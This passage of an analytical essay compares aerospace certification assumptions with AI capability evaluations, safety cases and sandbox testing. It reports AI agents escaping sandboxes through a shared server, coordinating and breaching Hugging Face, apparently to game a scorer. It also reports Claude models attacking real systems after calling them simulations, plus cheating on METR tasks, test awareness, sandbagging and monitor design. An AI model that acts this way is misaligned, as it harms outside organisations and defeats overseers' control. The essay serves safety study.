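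The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extends formal systems for managing safety risks to more of the industry, including charter operators and holders of production certificates. Companies with such a system must look for hazards in their own operations and act on them. The system gives them a place to collect warning signs, but staff still need to know which assumptions to watch.

In its guidance on assumptions, the FAA mentions service data mainly as a way to relax a precaution. A manufacturer that added margin because it lacked data may later use service experience to justify changes such as longer intervals between inspections. The same data could also show that a margin is too small, but someone would have to decide in advance which result would count against the assumption and what the company would do about it.

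### The cost of more documents

Most of these remedies add documentation, and on Ariane 5 the amount of documentation helped hide the assumption about BH from outside reviewers. If a project adds 1,000 assumption records and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each, reading them all takes 250 hours, more than six working weeks. The FAA already reviews only a small fraction of what manufacturers submit, and that fraction shrinks as the files grow.

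Extensive safety documentation can also give people false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed with 14 people on board. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly, had become a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed the dangers that caused the crash.

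This criticism is a reason to keep records short and rank the assumptions by risk, rather than leave them unwritten. Reviewers could spend a full day on each of the ten riskiest assumptions and a few minutes on each of the rest. Ranking also takes judgement, and the Ariane 5 engineers would have ranked BH low because they believed it had a large margin.

### Evidence that the reforms work

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of certification with and without these reforms. The FAA's reports mostly describe activity, such as policies issued and boards formed. In January 2023 the FAA appointed 24 experts to review Boeing's safety management and culture. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all. That many recommendations suggests that much still needed fixing after the 2020 law, but it does not measure whether Boeing's assumptions have become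 more accurate.

The redesigned MCAS is easier to test against experience. The FAA's estimate of December 2018 implied about 3.6 unintended activations per million flight hours with the original software, or 36 over ten million hours. If 1 crew in 100 failed to respond properly, as the FAA assumed, the original design would cause 0.36 crashes on average over those ten million hours, with a 70 per cent chance of none. If 1 crew in 10 failed, it would cause 3.6 on average, with about a 3 per cent chance of none. Ten million hours without an MCAS crash would therefore be good evidence for the repair only if pilots are considerably less reliable than the FAA assumed, as the three recorded flights suggest.

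Even a perfect record for MCAS would be weak evidence that the new procedures work, because regulators and engineers around the world examined that one function for 20 months after two crashes had shown them where to look. The procedures have to catch false assumptions about functions that nobody suspects, and such assumptions may come to light only after many years of flying.

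## Assumptions inside AI capability evaluations

AI developers replace their models too quickly to wait years for a false assumption to be discovered. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its test results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. Its release decisions therefore depend heavily on capability evaluations, tests of what a model can do. Developers derive these evaluations from threat models, much as aircraft makers derive their tests from lists of hazards.

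### From a threat model to a release decision

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments, under which the company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level, for example in biology that could assist weapons development.

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams. The CB-1 tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 included the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions written by experts. For CB-2, Anthropic asks teams of specialists to work on a demanding stand-in problem with the model's help, and graders score their reports.

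*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the results for Mythos 5.2 from its system card. The two scenarios concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare-earth elements. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and doing computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered. It decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2.

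Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company releases the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer.

| Link in the chain | Entry for Mythos 5.2 | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A well-resourced team wants a novel weapon but lacks scarce expertise | Missing expertise is what holds such teams back |
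| Threshold | The model can stand in for that expertise | Help short of this adds little danger |
| Tasks | Specialists work on a stand-in problem for up to 16 hours | Skill at the stand-in predicts skill at the real project |
| Result | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders can judge feasibility from a written report |
| Decision | CB-2 not reached; filters for the public, wider access for approved organisations | The filters work, and the approval process keeps dangerous users out |

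An auditor could follow the middle column and find every link in place, but these tests do not check the domain assumptions in the right-hand column.

Anthropic's decision also relies on a judgement about what score would be too high. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but says the public needs to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold. An aircraft maker has a maximum failure probability to meet, such as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Anthropic may have no sound way to calculate an equivalent, because nobody has observed a model replacing a weapons expert. It could still set a provisional score before each exercise, which would make it harder to change the standard after seeing the result.

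#### A threshold with new wording

Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give threat actors significant uplift, meaning they may do much better with a model than without one, but says the models do not meet the new threshold.

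The old wording might well have led to a different answer. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's version history that it changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". That is a respectable reason, because a company that learns more about a threat ought to correct its threshold. Ariane 5's engineers kept a requirement that no longer fitted, which contributed to the failure of Flight 501. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the substitution of expertise a reasonable primary scenario but worries about looking only at that path. A model could, for instance, make a competent team much faster without replacing anyone on it.

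#### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of biological thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention.

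For the "High" threshold, OpenAI also states its baseline for comparison, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline is an important assumption. If each new model were compared with last year's AI models, it might add only a little help, and a developer could pass every test while the total help to novices kept growing. Neither company puts a number on the help, so applying the terms "meaningful" and "functionally substitute" requires judgement.

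### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The CB-1 chain assumes that a model's score on biology questions indicates how much it can help an untrained person in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots.)

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, so they had to work out how to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who assessed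 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio between the groups is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Only nine people finished, so the ratio is fragile. With two more successes in the AI group, it would have been about 1.18.

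Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI increased success on a typical task of this kind 1.4-fold. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a reduction of about a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 86 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

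Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had reached 21 of them. An AI model may therefore help people get started and go further, even if few finish within eight weeks.

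So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion. It therefore does not show that AI was useless.

#### Why high scores did not produce more success

Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12 per cent to 27 per cent. Both figures were too high. Anyone who used test scores to predict laboratory success would probably have made a similar mistake.

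Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. In the cloning task, models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and participants with AI were no better at requesting the right materials than those without it. The second is that participants may have used the models poorly. Two fifths of those with AI never uploaded an image, though people who used AI more did not do better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching, such as keeping cells sterile.

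The trial also has domain assumptions. The researchers supplied a working laboratory, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, which made success easier than in a real project. But participants had eight weeks, could use AI only during the sessions, and could not ask another person for help. These limits made success harder than it would be for a determined group, which would face none of them. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

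A ratio also says nothing by itself about how much danger an AI model adds. The expected number of successful attempts is

attempts × chance of success without AI × uplift

Suppose that 100 people a year tried something harmful and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. One would succeed about every ten years. An uplift of 1.42 would shorten this to about seven years, and an uplift of 2.62, the top of the interval, would shorten it to about four. AI could also encourage more people to try, but a trial cannot measure this effect when the researchers recruit all the participants.

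#### The cost of overstating the risk

A false assumption can make a system look more dangerous than it is. If test scores overstate how much a model helps novices, a developer may block legitimate research for little gain in safety.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Fable 5 by about 85 per cent. The company wanted fewer false positives, and kept its bar on work that people could misuse, such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a further cut of about 40 per cent between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Fable still blocks most biology research tasks, but an older model answers the blocked requests.

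False positives are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. For every dangerous request it stops, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking 85 per cent fewer harmless requests would reduce that to about 150, provided the filter still caught the dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1.

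The novice trial is weak evidence for relaxing filters aimed at trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. AI's benefit to such users could be larger than in the trial, or it could be smaller because they need less help to begin with.

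### Carrying a result over to a stronger model

The best AI models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and participants received GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended. Citing the result as evidence that the models of late 2026 give novices little help would repeat a step in Boeing's reasoning about MCAS. Boeing kept the system's hazard rating after its authority had grown about fourfold. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models.

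Estimates of how much stronger the models have become depend on the measure. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time. In late 2025 it estimated this length at 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In March 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That is about a sixfold increase in a few months, though METR revised its set of tasks between the two estimates.

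Boeing could compare the old and new MCAS in the same unit, degrees of stabilizer movement, but a sixfold increase on software tasks does not imply a sixfold increase in how much a model helps someone learning to grow cells. With newer models, the laboratory result could be very different or almost the same, and as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a similar trial with them.

Developers repeat many of their less resource-intensive tests for each model rather than assuming that old results still apply. When evaluators do apply an earlier finding to a new model, they can state the conditions it depends on, so that later readers know when to reassess it. METR had judged that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and operating on their own. It extended this judgement to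 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it found no risk-critical changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world, and because the model's measured ability was in line with the trend. Similarly, the FAA advises manufacturers that rely on an older system's record to list the differences between the two systems.

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that a model that passed its tests would still be safe after a substantial increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that the evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It also found that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, though it thought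 the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models was low.

Anthropic's current threshold for AI research, by contrast, applies if the company either observes or expects AI that doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Mowshowitz reports that the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A rule like this can take effect earlier than one that depends on a test result, which would also be useful in biology if a developer expected its next model to cross CB-2.

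Mowshowitz argues that Mythos 5.2 has already crossed the research threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That interval includes 2, so he has a point that a doubling can't be ruled out with confidence. But the estimate concerned a different model inside the company, so his argument depends on his assumption that the two are reasonably close in capability.

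### Tests that stop short of the longest tasks

METR calls its measure the 50 per cent time horizon, and gives the length of each task as the time a skilled person needs. To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a falling curve to its successes, roughly of the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

where t is the length of the task, h the time horizon, and k a number that sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The estimate is most reliable when the suite contains many tasks both shorter and longer than h.

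The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR called measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise figures for models above it.

Five tasks are too few to show much about a model. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task will solve at least four of the five about 19 per cent of the time, while a model with an 80 per cent chance will do so about 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator who saw four successes could not confidently tell which of the two models produced them. METR can run each task several times, but repeated runs show only how a model handles those five tasks.

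Longer projects matter most for threats such as automated research or weapon development, which could take a skilled team weeks or months. This gap in testing resembles the one in Ariane 5's tests, which omitted the rocket's actual trajectory, except that METR disclosed the gap and limited its claims accordingly.

Closing the gap is also harder than adding one test run on a known trajectory. METR would have to design long tasks and find out how long people take to do them. If it wanted 50 tasks of a month each, and three people to attempt every one, this would require

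50 × 3 × 160 hours = 24,000 hours

or about 12 years of one person's work, by which time the models would have moved on. Even with many people working in parallel, the cost would be high.

Anthropic has some longer tasks of its own. According to METR's review of Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. METR's public suite could not have shown a result this strong. But outsiders cannot examine the tasks, so they have to rely on Anthropic's description of what the set covers.

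#### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of cheating attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same standard setup (METR, 2026). Cheating here means breaking the rules of a task or exploiting a loophole in it. Adding more long tasks would not have solved this problem. R&D World gives the estimates that resulted from three ways of counting the attempts.

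| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard it | About 71 hours (95 per cent interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

By the highest figure, the model could do work that takes a person nearly seven weeks. That is about 24 times the lowest figure, which, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, made the model look less capable than Mythos. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

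A company that wants to know whether a model will do honest work should count cheating as failure. But this rule can understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to finish the task properly. Counting cheating as success can overstate ability, because finding a flaw in a scoring program is easier than some of the tasks it scores. For a threat model about cyberattacks, though, finding such a flaw may be close to the dangerous skill. Evaluators should therefore choose the rule based on the threat model, before they see which rule gives the more reassuring result.

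Models that suspect they are being tested pose a related difficulty, because their behaviour in a test may not match their behaviour in use.

### Safety cases and the review of threat models

Some developers now present their evidence as an argument, much like an aircraft's safety case, instead of a list of test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses this structure for the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its eight numbered claims include that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that "Threat modeling is sufficient" (claim 7).

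Claim 7 is a domain assumption that outside readers can see and dispute, unlike Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Anthropic also lists limitations, including that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Still, tests derived from a list of threats cannot show that the list is complete, so someone has to look for threats that are not on it.

In September 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

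Outside review may help find missing threats. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of Anthropic's risk reports. The trust can also approve the reviewers. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. The independence of outside evaluators has limits, as it does in aviation. METR could publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text, a condition METR disclosed at the top.

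A company that releases a new model every few weeks has little time to rebuild the whole argument. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since the previous case and treated five of its eight claims, including claim 7, as unchanged. It accepted that greater capability had weakened some of its supporting claims but considered its conclusions still strong enough. Mowshowitz likes this format but fears that it lets a company explain away each small change separately, which encourages it to repeat old arguments that are no longer credible. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had a similar concern about cumulative changes to airplanes.

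## AI test incidents in 2026 and the limits of the comparison

A decision about whether to release a model cannot prevent harm that the model does while its developer is testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

Developers run these evaluations without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because they want to measure everything a model can do. This is safe only if the model cannot reach anything outside the test. Every such test therefore relied on the domain assumption that the model was isolated, and in both cases that assumption was false.

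### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is an evaluation in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In July, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents (models connected to software tools), each in an isolated computing environment called a sandbox. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software packages from an internal server they all shared.

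In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents exploited unknown flaws in this server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials left exposed online to compromise parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

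OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the shared server. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

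Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents that could not succeed honestly looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes the attack as a search for solutions, while METR thinks its main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had already found a way to produce passing answers, METR says, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check.

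OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared server; around this time an internal team sees some of their messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects suspicious activity; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
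| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face |
| 20 July | After a new alert, OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But by 5 July its responders knew that agents could take over the server. They fixed the flaws they had found, and OpenAI kept relying on the same service for isolation. The FAA made a similar choice after the Lion Air crash, when it let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

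One team had seen the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the messages' existence or significance. Similarly, FAA flight-test staff knew about the stronger MCAS, but key certification engineers did not.

### An internet connection that nobody checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. One model obtained several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

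Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the environments, built by an outside partner, Irregular, had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until the July search.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar objected that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone undetected even longer, since January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

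OpenAI's block on direct connections worked as its designers intended, but the design relied on a false assumption about the shared server. This resembles Ariane 5 and MCAS. Anthropic's environments, by contrast, did not meet the isolation requirement, and nobody had tested for the open connection, which an engineer could have found by trying to load a web page. That is closer to the 737 MAX's AOA DISAGREE alert.

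In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile rerun the models from points within the original transcripts, with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and partly to recklessness. In July, Anthropic had found it encouraging that an internal research model stopped by itself once it recognised that a target was real, but in most reruns that model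 continued the attack.

### What the frameworks said about testing

Before the incident, OpenAI had published a threat model that included models escaping their restrictions. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that models able to bypass sandboxing or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce all its other risks. If a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

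OpenAI had listed the hazard but not the likely route to it, and wrongly judged the hazard to be contained. OpenAI says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Its main lesson is that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction. The framework also treats escape mainly as a threat to OpenAI's oversight of other risks, with less emphasis on outsiders whom an escaped test might harm.

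The duty to halt depends on what a model can do, regardless of what it has already done. In August OpenAI slowed its work, pausing some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically. It had found that Astra, a model not involved in the attack, might have reached "Critical".

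AI Lab Watch's early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the framework's inclusion of misalignment during internal deployment, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify a level of assurance. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had focused on the work that seemed riskiest and had not covered every training and inference run that used tools.

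Anthropic's published risk work covered its internal coding agents, and since developing Mythos Preview the company had used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this work overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The company had considered a model breaking out of a closed environment but had paid too little attention to an environment that somebody else had left open.

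The general danger behind both companies' incidents had already been raised. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises a study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

### Where the comparison with aerospace holds

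Both companies applied an old risk judgement to stronger models, much as Boeing kept the same hazard rating for MCAS after making it more powerful. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and a much weaker model. An exercise containing only fictional companies seemed to carry little risk, and that was probably true for a model that could barely solve the challenges. By 2026 the models could work on one exercise for 10 to 34 hours and look for other routes when the intended one failed.

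They had also relied on a condition without testing it in the circumstances that mattered. OpenAI needed to know what would happen if a capable agent deliberately attacked the package server. Checking that packages install correctly and direct connections fail would not show this, just as Boeing's simulator sessions without alarms did not show how pilots would respond with the stick shaker running.

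People at both companies could have checked the assumption with information or tools they already had, so criticism of them is fairer than it would be if finding the error had required a new idea. It is less clear that anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves through a package server, but by early July OpenAI did not need to predict it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

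AI developers have no agreed severity scale like aviation's, which also covers failures that only reduce the safety margin. OpenAI's framework addresses "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The attack on Hugging Face was far below that level. OpenAI says its safeguards cover many lesser harms, but the framework sets no scale for them.

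Failure rates are even harder to predict. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where the task could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The rate depends so strongly on the task and the environment that engineers can't use either figure to predict the rate in the next evaluation. Flight conditions also change failure rates, but aircraft makers know much more about the conditions in which their airplanes will fly.

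Numbers of this kind also assume that failures do not look for opportunities. A cracked sensor does not search for the one computer that will accept its reading. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in a sandbox, and a developer runs 20,000 agents. The chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

and if agents can exchange messages, the others can then use the same gap. (The figures are illustrative.) The calculation treats the searches as independent, which is generous to the developer if the agents also help one another search.

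A capability threshold also differs from a design requirement. An engineer who has to keep a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour can add a second sensor. Developers don't design a model to stay below "Critical" in cybersecurity. They train it, measure it, and then decide what precautions it needs, so uncertainty is greatest during the measurement itself. A test airplane is also dangerous, but its designers have calculated its performance before a pilot takes off.

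Much of this difficulty concerns the model rather than the sandbox. People design the sandbox, so they can write requirements for it, test it against them and record their assumptions. The aerospace comparison is therefore strongest for the sandbox, which failed in both incidents.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an airplane, a language model may recognise an evaluation from its contents and behave differently as a result.

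In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and then tested the models in scenarios that gave them a reason to act covertly. The rate of covert actions by o3, an OpenAI model, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But in one set of results, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

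How much might it explain? Suppose both pairs of figures described the same runs, and a model that recognised a test never misbehaved. If recognition were spread evenly over the runs, it would reduce the rate only to

13% × (1 − 0.206) ÷ (1 − 0.02) ≈ 10.5%

and most of the fall would have some other cause. If recognition were concentrated in the runs with the most obvious temptation, it could account for almost all of it, because 20.6 per cent is more than 13 per cent. Models may also recognise a test without writing it down. The average alone does not settle the matter.

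OpenAI's framework includes a related problem, "sandbagging", in which a model's performance in an evaluation differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. It lists this as a research category, which means OpenAI is still developing the threat model and the measurements.

The older worry was that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. The Anthropic incidents add the reverse problem, in which a model treats the real world as a test. Mythos 5 justified harmful actions on the real internet by writing that it was in a simulation. Making tests more realistic helps with the older problem but may worsen the reverse one, since a model that has met many convincing simulations has more reason to mistake the real world for another simulation.

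Simulated repeats cannot easily resolve this. In Anthropic's replications, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5 in the version described above. In the repeats of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real environment they might stop, or they might wrongly convince themselves that it was also simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation.

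An aircraft test result transfers to real flights if the engineers reproduce the relevant physical conditions. Engineers testing an AI model also have to consider what the model infers about the test conditions, and the model's own account of what it inferred is weak evidence.

### Which aerospace remedies transfer

Checking assumptions directly is the practice that transfers best to AI evaluations, because it requires neither a failure rate nor a theory of what a model believes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a solution. Verifying the seal would have exposed the open connection, and confirming that solutions exist addresses the problem of unsolvable tasks, which led so many of OpenAI's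 agents to look for ways to cheat.

Anthropic also changed the wording of test prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The old sentence is a domain assumption that may be false, while the new one is a requirement that still makes sense if the connection is open. A model can disobey a requirement, so the sealed environment is still necessary, but the new wording does not give the model a false reason to treat real systems as simulated.

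Repairs that reduce dependence on an assumption also carry over to AI evaluations. Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, as MCAS had relied on a single sensor. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added layers. OpenAI restricts network access at two separate levels and has expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says the present system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is a test on a known case, so it gives less assurance about unfamiliar ones.

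Extra layers help only if they do not fail together, as the two SRIs on Ariane 5 did. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that checks network traffic should be harder to mislead in this way, because an internet connection looks the same whatever the model writes about it.

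An assumption record would take little work to adopt. For isolation, it could name the person responsible, the latest test, and the changes that would require checking the isolation again, such as a stronger model, a new partner or a new shared service. OpenAI says that establishing security guarantees once is not enough. Aviation's table of severities and permitted rates is not worth copying at present, because developers would have to fill it with numbers that nobody can support.

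#### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. A safety case written for release would not cover the period in which both sets of incidents happened. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, which would be made earlier in development.

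A safety case seems to belong here. Before a run began, the developer would have to claim that the model could not affect outside systems, and give its evidence. For ExploitGym, a critical reader could have asked what else the package server could do. But the safety case could also become a formality, as the Nimrod's did. A developer that starts many runs a week will be tempted to copy the previous case, including the claim about isolation, which most needs rechecking.

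OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework covers models deployed externally and, only in some cases, internal deployment that could lead to models circumventing oversight. A safety case with the same scope could leave out an evaluation.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

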